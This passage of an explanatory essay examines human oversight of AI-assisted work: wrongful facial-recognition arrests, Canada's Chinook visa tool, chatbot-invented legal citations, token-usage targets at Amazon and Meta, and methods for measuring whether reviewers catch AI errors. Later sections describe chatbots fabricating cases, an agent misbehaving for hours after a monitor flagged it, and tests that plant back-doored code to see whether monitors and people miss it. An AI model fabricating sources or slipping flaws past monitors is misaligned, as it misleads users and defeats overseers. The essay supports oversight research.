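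More of these people are now suing. Robert Dillon alleges in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, let the software "stand in for an investigation". US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota. She is seeking $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*.

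Osorio's suit has produced the clearest ruling so far. According to his complaint, Florence's policy treats a match only as a lead, but the policy apparently failed to prevent his arrest. Prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he wasn't at the bank when someone presented the fraudulent cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss his claim against the detective on 6 November 2026. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests that rest on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and saw "good reason" to think that nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has yet to decide whether he is personally liable.

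Detroit changed its rules under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, another man its police had wrongly arrested. Officers there can no longer request a warrant based only on a match and a photo lineup. Indiana has a similar state law, and a committee in New Jersey has advanced a bill on matches in warrant applications. These rules improve on "lead only" because they address the specific shortcut officers were taking. A judge can also check the warrant application for other evidence, whereas a department's internal policy depends on supervisors to enforce it.

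### Chinook and Canadian visa refusals

Chinook, which Canada's immigration department introduced in 2018, is a Microsoft Excel tool that copies applicants' details from the department's case system into a spreadsheet, so that an officer can work through many visitor, student or worker applications on one screen. It also helps officers produce refusal notes from standard wording. It uses no AI and, unlike the Home Office's IPIC, doesn't recommend a decision, but it shows how processing applications in bulk can destroy a record.

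Officially, an officer considers each application and its supporting documents, then enters the decision and reasons in the case system. In practice, officers using Chinook made working notes in the spreadsheet and transferred only the final notes. The department then deleted the spreadsheets, as one of its officials explained in an affidavit for *Ocran*, a Federal Court case. The department maintained that everything important ended up in the case system.

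The recorded reasons for a refusal could be a few standard sentences that would fit thousands of applicants, typically that the officer was not satisfied that the applicant would leave Canada at the end of the stay. The working notes might have shown whether the officer doubted a particular bank statement or never opened it. Without those notes, the applicant's lawyer has to argue from the standard sentences and the file.

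The Federal Court has generally accepted short reasons from visa officers, but it has been less willing to accept reasons that don't respond to the evidence. Under *Vavilov*, a 2019 Supreme Court decision, a judge asks whether a decision was reasonable in light of its reasons and the record. In *Patel* (2020), the Federal Court set aside a refusal and held that a heavy caseload doesn't excuse an officer from responding to the applicant's evidence. If a student shows ample savings and the officer refuses for lack of funds without explaining why, the refusal is vulnerable whether the officer typed the sentence or picked it from a menu. An applicant who wins normally gets a new decision by another officer, not a visa.

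Applicants have had less success challenging the software itself. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that the use of Chinook made the decision unreasonable. The judge mistakenly accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but he found that an officer had made the decision and upheld it. He wrote that focusing on the tool "would elevate process over substance".

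That is a sensible way to review reasons, but it can miss refusals made without reading the evidence. Suppose an officer refuses 50 applications with the same paragraph and opens none of the files. In some of the 50, the paragraph will happen to fit the evidence. Those refusals can survive a review of their substance, and the notes that might have shown how the officer made them no longer exist.

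The department has since added tools that do use machine learning. In 2018 it tested models for sorting visitor visa applications from China and India, and in 2022 it extended the approach to other countries. The models can approve a routine applicant's eligibility without an officer's assessment, but an officer still checks whether the person is admissible to Canada, and only officers can refuse an application. In July 2025 the department also began including officers' final decision notes, but not their working notes, with many refusal letters. Applicants previously had to request the decision notes and wait for them.

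### Invented cases in legal briefs

Chatbots can invent court cases with convincing names and numbers, and some lawyers have cited these cases in filings without looking them up. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing already certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into the law it relies on. Many firms add a policy on AI, which usually requires a person to check every citation.

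Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It contained around 500 cases in November 2025 and had passed 1,000 by spring 2026, with more arriving every day. The count is a poor measure of how law firms behave, because many of the filings came from people representing themselves. It also leaves out any invented material that neither the other side nor the judge noticed.

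In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known law firms in New York, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a filing with invented and inaccurate citations. The firm had rules and training on the use of AI, but acknowledged that its people had not followed them. A second review, meant to catch bad citations from any source, also missed the errors. Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, on the other side of the case, found them. Opposing lawyers are unusually good reviewers because they have a strong incentive to check citations and lose nothing by reporting bad ones. Visa applicants and people in jail rarely have such a reviewer.

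### What judges accept as proof of checking

Anyone with a legal database can check in minutes whether a cited case exists. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that first made the problem of invented citations famous, the judge ordered the lawyers to produce the opinions they had cited, and they filed texts that ChatGPT had made up. The judge did not need a draft or log to discover this.

A law firm's AI policy mostly affects who gets the blame. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a lawyer at the firm Butler Snow put citations invented by ChatGPT into two motions, although the firm required approval to use AI for research. The judge reprimanded him and two colleagues who had put their names to the motions without checking them, and removed all three from the case. She didn't punish the firm, which had warned its staff and investigated promptly. England's High Court was stricter about management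 in *Ayinde*, also from 2025. It held that guidance alone is not enough, and that the leaders of the profession should expect to be asked what practical steps they have taken.

A police narrative is much harder to check. There may be a recording, but it won't include everything the officer saw, so a judge who wants to know whether the officer reviewed the draft needs to see the draft. Facial recognition is in between, because a judge can't tell from a resemblance whether police have the right person but can ask for evidence that doesn't depend on it, such as a phone's location or a fingerprint.

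Since December 2023, a notice from Canada's Federal Court has required a declaration when a document prepared for a lawsuit contains AI-generated content. An applicant's lawyer who drafts a paragraph with a chatbot has to declare it. The notice doesn't cover the official record of the decision under review, so it doesn't require the immigration department to declare which software sorted the application or supplied the wording of the refusal.

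## Targets for using AI and how staff meet them

In 2026 some software engineers had an incentive to show that they used AI heavily, whereas police officers and lawyers may prefer to say little about how much of their work AI did. The engineers' companies counted how much AI they used, colleagues turned the counts into rankings, and some engineers responded by giving AI agents work that nobody needed.

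A usage target is a goal for how often or how much staff use AI, regardless of what they produce with it. Employers set such targets partly because use is easy to measure. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) introduces a memo in which Amazon tells its engineers that it would rather judge them by long-term outcomes, but that these come late and are hard to measure or to separate from other trends. If a team starts using a coding agent in March and releases a popular feature in September, the agent may have helped, but so may a new manager or an easier project. By contrast, the company can count each day's log-ins and tokens (the units of text in which AI companies measure and bill use) that same evening.

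Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, that most of us won't try a new way of working without an incentive. Amazon's *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development* (2026) reports that its best teams all slowed down at first while they learned to work with the models, so an engineer who gives up in the second week never sees the benefit. This is a fair argument for a temporary target that gets people to try the tools, but a weaker one for counting tokens, which depend heavily on how someone works. Suppose two engineers each ask an agent to fix the same fault, and each fix takes 20 steps. One engineer points the agent to the right file, so it reads 10,000 tokens at each step and 200,000 in all. The other lets it reread 200,000 tokens of code at each step, which comes to 4 million, and would rank far higher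 on token use for the same fix.

### Claudeonomics at Meta

A Meta employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models. It ranked the top 250 token users among more than 85,000 staff and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that the top user used 281 billion. That is about 400 times the average per employee. Munis estimates that this person's use could have cost Meta over $1.4 million at a list price of $5 per million tokens. The real bill may have been much lower, because AI companies usually charge less for text that a model has just read.

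Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their token totals, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. The totals don't show how common this was, because an engineer running a dozen agents on a real project would also use an enormous number of tokens.

The leaderboard disappeared in April, two days after The Information reported on it. According to its closing notice, the reason was that its data had been shared outside the company, and Meta said that the employee had taken it down without being asked. The closure is therefore poor evidence that Meta had turned against counting tokens. Meta had a separate official dashboard of token use, aimed mainly at software engineers. It had also told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, and it offered its highest performers much larger bonuses. Employees who can't easily prove their impact may hope that high token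 use will be accepted as evidence of it.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, encouraged that hope. He said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. "Keep doing it," he said. "No limit." We can infer very little from this about what the same spending would do for anyone else, because Bosworth already considered this engineer his best.

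### Amazon's target and the Kirorank leaderboard

Amazon aimed to have over 80% of its developers using AI weekly, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. Its retail division separately aimed for 80% of engineering teams to adopt "AI-native" practices, meaning that they build AI into all their work. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026), which summarises Business Insider's report on an internal document, says about 60% of teams had done so in February. The division also expected at least 25 teams to increase their output tenfold during the year. According to People Matters, the document refers to Goodhart's law but still tells teams to "set clear adoption and engagement targets".

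A group of employees built Kirorank to rank colleagues by their activity on Kiro, Amazon's AI coding platform, and heavy users earned badges on the company's internal directory. Amazon later said that Kirorank "was not a formal or approved tool".

Amazon had told staff that token counts wouldn't affect performance reviews, but Roytburg reports that several employees told the Financial Times they thought managers looked at the counts anyway. "Managers are looking at it," one says in PYMNTS's *Amazon Workers Say Pressure Leads to Needless AI Use*. Amazon replied that it had no central mandate to use AI tools, and that it tracked tokens to understand cost and efficiency. An engineer who told 404 Media about cheating on the leaderboard said that management had complained during a performance review that the engineer wasn't using AI enough. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*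 (2026) gives this account at more length. Amazon's policy and the engineer's account could both be accurate, because one manager can bring up AI use even if the formal process ignores it, and other staff would still hear about it.

Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) reports that employees said colleagues had set MeshClaw agents to do unnecessary work to consume tokens. MeshClaw is an internal product for creating agents that connect to workplace software and act for the user. The engineer who gamed Kirorank automated prompts unrelated to the job and called it "the most fun I've had at work".

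Amazon's official weekly target doesn't explain this behaviour very well. An employee who asks a chatbot one question presumably counts as a user for that week, so running an agent all night wouldn't help meet the target. The leaderboard rewarded volume, and the belief that managers were comparing totals also encouraged it. A company that audited only its formal targets would have missed both incentives.

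(Tokenmaxxing is also an awkward case for the definition of a workaround. The engineer gets past an obstacle, but the obstacle is the measure itself, and no work gets finished.)

Amazon closed its Kirorank leaderboard on 29 May, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees*. Amazon announced internally that the leaderboard had achieved its purpose of making people aware of AI, but several employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that the leaderboard had pushed up costs and asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

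Needless AI output visibly adds to computing bills, but it also takes up the time of any colleague who receives it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, reports that Tobias Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, complained in September of "slop grenades", meaning AI-written emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review. Lütke had earlier called using AI "a baseline expectation". When AI use is measured in tokens, people who send such emails and code look like keen adopters.

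### The October memo

Amazon published its memo to engineers on 27 October. It calls token use, adoption of AI tools, and counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" measures, mainly because they are "disconnected from what matters". Using them as targets could raise costs and make software more complicated.

The memo then defends the metrics, saying Amazon has found that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and expects this to continue for some time. Its two reasons, quoted in Tilo (2026), *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, are that the teams that have embraced AI the most are delivering more, and that people who aren't adopting AI or raising their output measures are "falling behind". Engineers may therefore use the numbers, "with care and judgement", when they think about their careers and their organisation's performance.

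Tilo points out that the memo doesn't say whether Amazon uses the numbers in formal reviews or promotions. That omission matters more than the warning about targets. An engineer who reads that token use is appropriate to consider when thinking about a career will reasonably conclude that someone else may consider it too. The engineer then has an incentive to use more tokens, whether or not Amazon calls the measure a target.

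### Whether the correlation would survive a reward

When nobody is looking at token counts, tokens are a by-product of work, so people with more to do tend to use more. Once the count matters, people can produce tokens without the work. In this invented example, two engineers whose managers think they use too little AI each leave an agent running, which adds 60 million tokens a month:

| Engineer | Features released | Tokens before (millions) | Tokens after (millions) |
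|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 70 |
| B | 2 | 20 | 80 |
| C | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| D | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| E | 5 | 50 | 50 |

Before the change, the correlation between tokens and features is 1, the highest possible. Afterwards it is about −0.6, although everyone releases the same features as before, and the company pays for 270 million tokens instead of 150 million. Real data would be messier, and a few cheats among thousands of engineers might barely change the correlation. But low users have the strongest reason to pad their counts, and their padding lowers the correlation most.

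Even a genuine correlation between AI use and output needn't mean that AI use causes more useful output. Good teams with modern, well-organised code may both adopt AI early and deliver more. The measure of output also matters, because an agent that writes more code will raise the number of code changes almost by definition. Amazon acknowledges in its account of its frontier teams that commits (saved code changes) are surging across the industry while features delivered to customers haven't kept pace. In a ten-day sprint at Prime Video, six engineers made 556 commits against a baseline of 96, nearly six times as many. The estimate for the whole project fell from 90 weeks to 24, a factor of less than four. The 24 weeks was a revised forecast rather than a measured completion time, as AI Engineer notes in a summary of an Amazon talk.

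A pilot in Amazon's retail business is better evidence, and it counts against using token totals as a guide. The company studied more than 50 ordinary teams working through their normal backlogs. The 25 that changed their working practices as well as their tools did better than those that only added AI to their existing practices. According to Kiro's *Frontier engineering teams don’t just adopt AI tools*, the median gain among the teams that reorganised their work was 4.5-fold. The other teams had AI too, so using it can't by itself explain the difference. It would be useful to know how many tokens each group consumed, because if the totals were similar, the correlation in the memo would be a poor guide to which teams were doing well.

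The closure of the Kirorank leaderboard gave Amazon a chance to test whether staff had been padding their token counts. If they had, token use should have dropped sharply in June among those who had climbed the ranking, while they released about as many features as before. If they had been using the tokens for useful work, their output should have fallen too, probably after a delay. Treadwell's appeal in the same week, or new models that need more or fewer tokens for a task, could also have changed token use, so Amazon would have to compare these staff with engineers who had ignored the leaderboard.

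Amazon could run a stronger test by hiding individual and team usage figures from the managers of a randomly chosen half of its teams, and telling engineers whether their own managers could see the figures. After two or three quarters, it could check whether increases in AI use predicted later increases in output equally well in both halves. The measure of output would have to be something that nobody gets credit for during the test, such as whether customers still use a feature three months after release. If the link were clearly weaker where managers could see the usage figures, the memo's defence of those figures would fail.

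### Normalised deployments

Treadwell wanted staff to concentrate on better products instead of usage, and Amazon has adopted a measure called normalised deployments. Human Resources Director reports that the measure tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code, while the Miami Herald describes it as AI-assisted code that ships. Amazon's account of its frontier teams defines "normalized deployment velocity" as the number of features a team deploys per sprint (a short, fixed work period), compared with the team's own past. The measure would count people under the first description but releases under the other two, and staff would game those counts differently.

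The idea is also older than the trouble with Kirorank. In AWS's *Quantifying the Impact of Developer Experience*, Jim Haughwout, who runs Amazon's internal developer tools, explains a measure borrowed from the company's warehouses:

cost to serve software = total cost of delivering software ÷ units delivered

Many teams count each deployment, or release of a change into live use, as one unit. Teams that can't release whenever they like, such as those building mobile apps, count approved code changes instead. By this measure, Amazon's costs fell 15.9% in 2024.

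Deployments are much harder to fake than token use, because someone has to write a change, get it through tests and release it to customers, which leaves a record. But a team can still raise its count by splitting its work into smaller releases. A team that costs $100,000 a month and deploys 20 times spends $5,000 per deployment. If it splits every release in two, the figure falls to $2,500, and the team appears twice as efficient while shipping the same software. Small releases are often good practice because they are easier to check and undo, so an outsider can't tell from the count whether the team is being careful or padding its numbers. If the measure covers only AI-assisted code, an engineer can write a change by hand and have an agent tidy the comments so that it counts.

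Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* transcribes a talk in which Bethany Otto of Amazon addresses Goodhart's law. She says that teams want to deliver for customers and that Amazon compares each team only with its own past. That comparison removes the temptation to outdo colleagues, which drove Kirorank, but a team can still split its releases a little more each quarter, and it has a reason to keep its first quarter slow. Otto also says that teams choose the unit that represents them best. This is sensible because their work varies so much, but a team might choose the unit that is easiest to increase.

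Amazon's main protection is to pair the measure with what it calls tension metrics, which should get worse if speed is damaging quality. One is the number of high-severity tickets, the reports of serious faults. This would catch a team that ships broken code, though not one that ships features nobody wants. It also has to be a plain count. Amazon says that incident-related tickets per deployment have fallen by 32.5% since 2022, but that ratio improves automatically when teams split their releases. Ten incidents in 100 deployments is 10%, and the same ten incidents in 200 smaller deployments is 5%. I'd read nothing sinister into Amazon's figure, which may well reflect safer software, but a ratio like this can't guard against the most obvious way of gaming deployments. (After outages early in the year, Amazon also promised closer scrutiny of AI-assisted changes to its most critical systems,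 Fortune (2026) reported.)

### The lowest and highest users

The memo advises managers to look at people at the 10th percentile of AI adoption to learn why they aren't using AI effectively, and at people at the 90th to see whether heavy use brings a matching gain in delivery. This is a better use of flawed numbers than ranking people, because a manager who asks why someone rarely uses AI may discover that the tool can't handle an old codebase. The memo also tells engineers that if AI doesn't help with their work, "that is a finding, not a failing", and that they should write down why and tell their colleagues and manager.

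Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, doubts that engineers will feel free to report that AI doesn't suit their work, because the same memo that invites negative findings also provides for monitoring the people most likely to have them. The worry seems justified, particularly as someone is always in the bottom tenth for AI use, however much everyone uses it. An engineer can get out of the bottom tenth with a few needless agent runs, which pushes a colleague in. Someone who simply dislikes the tools could submit a plausible finding that AI doesn't suit the work, and a manager who doesn't know the code would struggle to tell it from a genuine one.

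Heavy AI users have to put more effort into gaming a usage target, since they also have to show completed work. The easiest way is to have agents generate output that the manager also counts, such as many small code changes, so that AI use and measured output rise together. A manager would discover this by asking what customers got from the work, but not by comparing the two figures.

It also matters whether the percentiles refer to teams or to individuals. Tilo says the advice is about teams at the low end, while Osmonbekov says it is about users within a manager's team. In a team of eight, the bottom tenth is one person, and everyone will know who it is. Amazon's own research supports looking at teams. Otto says that a study of tens of thousands of developers over five years found that people who reviewed code unusually fast tended to return to their team's average, and that the team's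 pace was the strongest influence on an individual's. Someone who uses AI little may therefore be on a team whose work leaves little for it to do, and a manager who questions only that person is unlikely to find this out. An engineer who wants to avoid questions can aim for the middle, because the memo's advice gives managers no reason to look there.

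## Measuring the gap

Amazon's managers can look up how much AI each engineer uses. It is harder to find out whether anyone checks the AI's output, because a reviewer who has read a case usually presses the same button as one who hasn't. Many organisations rely on the agreement rate, which is the share of AI outputs that reviewers accept unchanged. Their software already supplies this figure, but on its own it shows almost nothing about the quality of review.

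### Agreement rate and catch rate

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 400 are wrong. Reviewers override 100 recommendations, including 80 of the wrong ones.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepted | 9,580 | 320 | 9,900 |
| Reviewer overrode | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The agreement rate is 99%, but the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers detect, is 20% (80 of 400). A perfect reviewer would have overridden all 400 wrong recommendations and no others, for an agreement rate of 96%, only three percentage points below the team that missed 320 errors. A team that overrode 400 correct recommendations and accepted every wrong one would also score 96%.

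The agreement rate becomes more useful once someone knows how often the AI is wrong, because reviewers can't catch more errors than they make overrides:

highest possible catch rate = (1 − agreement rate) ÷ AI's error rate

Here that is 1% ÷ 4%, or 25%. The formula can show that review is poor, but not that it is good. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) treats the 95% agreement between Spanish police and VioGén as a reason to ask whether officers use their own judgement. The officers could have corrected every error if VioGén's score is wrong in 5% of cases or fewer, but at most a quarter of the errors if it is wrong in 20%.

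The catch rate can mislead too, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore requires measuring the catch rate together with how often people leave correct output alone. The invented team overrode only 0.2% of the correct recommendations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well people can tell correct output from errors and how readily they object.

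Even with both figures, the table could describe two very different teams. One reads every case but overrides only when nearly certain, and it needs an easier way to object. The other reads one case in five thoroughly and accepts the rest unread, and it needs more time.

The number 400 isn't in any log, so somebody has to estimate it by rechecking a random sample of cases against the evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes this for AI companies' own research. A company would take random subsets of AI outputs and record whether a person had reviewed each one, how much AI had helped with the review, what defects turned up later and how long they took to find.

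In the example, an auditor could recheck all 100 overrides and a random 300 of the 9,900 accepted cases. If 10 of the 300 are wrong, reviewers missed about 330 errors in total, which puts the catch rate at about 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 31%. At 15 minutes a case, this takes 100 hours. The auditor also has to be better at spotting errors than the reviewers. An auditor who notices only half the errors would find five in the sample and report a catch rate of 33%, making the review look better than it is. The EDPS points out that sampling finds errors after they have taken effect and doesn't help people whose cases weren't in the sample.

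### Watching people work and asking about it

Rechecking can show that reviewers miss errors, but someone has to spend time with the reviewers to find out why. Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that most research on human oversight of AI either consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or is conceptual, so an organisation can't learn much about its own reviewers from the literature.

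With permission, an observer sits beside a reviewer for whole shifts, including the busiest hours, and notes when each case arrives, what the reviewer looks at and what happens next. These notes describe the real steps, including those outside the software, such as a phone call or the paper notes of the physician in the invented clinic. Interviews add the reasons for these steps. Reviewers asked "Do you check the AI's output?" tend to give the official answer. "Take me through the last recommendation you rejected" is harder to answer from the policy document, and some reviewers may not remember rejecting one.

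People are more careful when someone is watching, as the nurses in the barcode study probably were. In interviews, they may leave out anything that could get them into trouble, so the interviewer should be someone outside their chain of command who can keep names out of the findings. If the AI is wrong in 4% of cases, an observer who watches 200 cases will encounter only about eight errors and may not recognise them.

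Cost also limits the use of ethnography and interviews about specific incidents. In *Detecting Workarounds in Business Processes*, Weinzierl, Wolf and colleagues (2020) accept that these methods can establish how and why workarounds arise, but argue that large volumes of data need automated methods. Automated methods start with the records the software already keeps.

### What hospital logs record

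American hospitals have unusually detailed logs because privacy rules require them. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* traces the requirement to a security rule from 2005, well before most hospitals had electronic records. According to *Anesthesia Clinical Workload Estimated From Electronic Health Record Documentation*, the system stores the action, the time, the patient and the user whenever a clinician's click displays or changes patient data.

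Researchers soon found other uses for these logs. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) found 102 studies from a two-and-a-half-year period that measured how clinicians use the software. Forty relied on measures calculated by the software's vendor, which are convenient but contain the vendor's assumptions. According to the correction to that review (2022), one vendor, Cerner, counted a minute as active if the user made more than 15 keystrokes or 3 mouse clicks, or moved the mouse more than 1,700 pixels. It also counted periods in which logged events came less than 45 seconds apart. A physician who sits still for two minutes and reads an AI draft closely might not count as active, while one who scrolls straight to the signature box would.

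A very short time in a log is good evidence that nobody read the case, which is why Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds was so damaging. But the reviewer may have stepped away during a long one, so it is only weak evidence that somebody did. A log also can't establish that a clinician took in a note, only when the software presented it. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* notes that lawyers in malpractice cases can use the log to establish whether that was at once or hours after a colleague wrote the note.

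Timestamps are better at measuring delay. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes adding up three delays when an AI agent misbehaves: the time until an automated monitor flags it, until a person looks at the flag, and until someone fixes the problem. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor took up to 15 minutes and a person began looking 3 minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours. Measuring only how quickly people open alerts would have made that response look excellent.

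Logs also have gaps that analysts must fill by guesswork. In the anaesthesia study, the researchers couldn't reliably tell from the log which operation an action belonged to, so they matched actions by patient and dropped patients who had more than one operation within a month. To track people's review of AI output, a log has to connect the original output, the reviewer's actions and the final decision, but the Draft One log that EFF examined didn't do this. When a log looks complete, the standard way to validate it is a time-and-motion study, in which an observer records what people do and compares it with the log.

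### Workarounds that stand out in a log

Researchers had studied nurses' workarounds only through observation and interviews. *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds* (Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues, 2021) combined those methods with data from hospital software. Once fieldwork has identified a workaround, an analyst can look for traces of it in the software's logs. For example, if nurses save up their measurements and enter them at the end of a shift, the log shows a burst of entries just before the shift changes.

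A framework called SWORD looks for workarounds that nobody has described yet. It compares each case with the average on measures such as duration, number of people involved and time between two steps, then ranks the most unusual cases for an expert to explain. Researchers tried it on a week of data from University Medical Center Utrecht, covering 341 emergency visits and 31 stays on a nursing ward. After interviewing a physician from each department for about 90 minutes, they had identified 11 types of workaround.

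In the log, one emergency visit appeared to have lasted more than three days, although patients always leave that department within 24 hours. A physician explained that the software wouldn't discharge a patient until a nurse had entered certain checks, even irrelevant ones such as a pain score for someone with breathing trouble. On busy days the patients went home anyway, and staff moved their names to a list meant for people elsewhere in the hospital, marked "administrative", until someone had time to enter the checks. Neither the log nor the physicians could have revealed much about nurses who phoned the pharmacy instead of looking up a prescription, since the calls left no trace in the data and the physicians might not have known about them.

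Comparison with the average has a more serious weakness for anyone studying AI review, because it becomes less able to detect an unofficial procedure as the procedure becomes more common. If all but one reviewer on a team have stopped opening files, a case with an unopened file is average, and the method will flag the reviewer who still reads everything as the anomaly.

Weinzierl and colleagues instead used deep learning, testing their method on three public logs in 2020 and a later version on four in *Detecting temporal workarounds in business processes* (2022). The method works best on processes with few variations and many different activities. The model needs labelled examples, but nobody had a log with the real workarounds marked, so the researchers inserted artificial ones. Good results therefore show that the model can find the kinds of workaround it was trained on, but it might do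 worse on those that staff invent. An AI review queue has few variations, which should help, but it may record only two activities, opening a case and accepting it, which would leave the model little to learn from.

*Forging the LongSWORD* (Löhr, Bartelheimer and colleagues, 2024) extends SWORD and identifies a problem common to all these methods. Software finds departures easily, but has trouble distinguishing workarounds from other departures that look similar. A reviewer who skips a step leaves the same gap in the log whether they did it by mistake, to save time or to hide something.

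### Replaying a case against the official procedure

Conformance checking compares the recorded steps with a model of the official procedure, so it can find a departure even when everyone makes it. One common version is token replay. (These tokens are markers in a process model, not the units of text that Amazon and Meta counted.)

Suppose the official procedure for reviewing an AI score has five steps: receive the case, open the file, read the AI score, record reasons, decide. The model of this procedure has a slot before each step and one at the end. A token starts in the first slot. Each step consumes the token in the slot before it and produces one in the slot after it, so the next step can happen only after the previous one. By convention, the starting token counts as produced, and removing the token from the last slot counts as consuming it. A case that follows all five steps therefore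 produces six tokens and consumes six.

Now replay a case in which the reviewer received it, read the score and decided:

1. Receiving the case consumes the starting token and puts one in the slot before "open file".
2. The next recorded event is reading the score, which needs a token from the slot after "open file". That slot is empty, so the software inserts a token and counts it as missing. The token before "open file" stays where it is.
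3. Deciding needs a token from the slot after "record reasons". The software inserts a second missing token, and the token before "record reasons" stays behind too.
4. The decision puts a token in the last slot, and the software removes it.

The case has 2 missing tokens, 4 consumed, 2 remaining and 4 produced. Fitness, the usual score, combines them:

fitness = ½(1 − missing/consumed) + ½(1 − remaining/produced)

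That gives ½(1 − 2/4) + ½(1 − 2/4) = 0.5. The position of each missing token also identifies the skipped step, as *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) explains, and this is usually more useful than the score:

| What the reviewer did | Missing | Consumed | Remaining | Produced | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five steps in order | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Opened the file only after deciding | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.83 |
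| Never opened the file | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Recorded no reasons | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Never opened the file, recorded no reasons | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |

A reviewer who never opened the file gets 0.80, the same as one who recorded no reasons but may have checked the score against the file thoroughly. A reviewer who opens the file only after deciding gets a slightly higher number, although the file can't have affected the decision.

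*A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking* (2020) notes that a log's fitness differs from the average fitness of its cases, because the calculation first adds up the tokens from every case. If 90 cases follow the procedure and 10 skip both steps, the average is 0.95 but the log's fitness is about 0.97, because cases with skipped steps move fewer tokens and so count less toward the log's score. The paper also describes token flooding, in which a case that strays far from the model makes the software insert many extra tokens. Some of these tokens can allow later steps that the model should have blocked.

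The score also depends on how the model is drawn. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) shows that adding one silent transition, a step that leaves no event in the log, can change the score. Comparing one department's 0.9 with another's 0.8 therefore means little unless both were measured against the same model.

Many organisations don't have a usable process model. *Using process mining for workarounds analysis in context* (2023) found that, at one small or medium-sized company, incomplete official models made workarounds harder to detect and people still had to interpret the software's findings. AI policies are often even harder to check, because "review the output before use" doesn't correspond to any event that software records. An analyst can substitute "open the file", but that measures whether people opened the file rather than whether they reviewed the output.

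### Seeded errors

Organisations can measure more directly whether reviewers notice errors by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the workflow. The method is well established outside AI. Pistillo and colleagues point out that American clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions.

Airports measure this gap continuously. Real bombs and guns are so rare in hand baggage that screeners get almost no practice at finding them, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Threat image projection therefore inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener spots it and gives the screener feedback. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that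 screeners at one European airport found 88% of the projected threats. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose performance falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

The EDPS suggests using projection as a model for overseeing automated decisions. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's guidance on auditing AI, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information among its options. But there is little sign that many organisations do this. Apollo has planted failures in the work of AI agents to test the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable published test of the people behind those monitors. (The Claude Code experiment tested paid outsiders, not a company's own reviewers.)

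One proposal is to plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, throughout the work of a company's AI agents and count how many get past both the monitors and the people. That total would mix flaws that no person saw with flaws that a reviewer saw and missed. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50, so even an excellent reviewer would never see most of the planted flaws. A company needs to know what share of the flaws reached a person, and what share of those the person caught.

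### How many errors to plant

Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 60 seeded errors. The estimated catch rate is 20%, but another 60 could easily have given a different answer. A common way to express this is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of seeded errors and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

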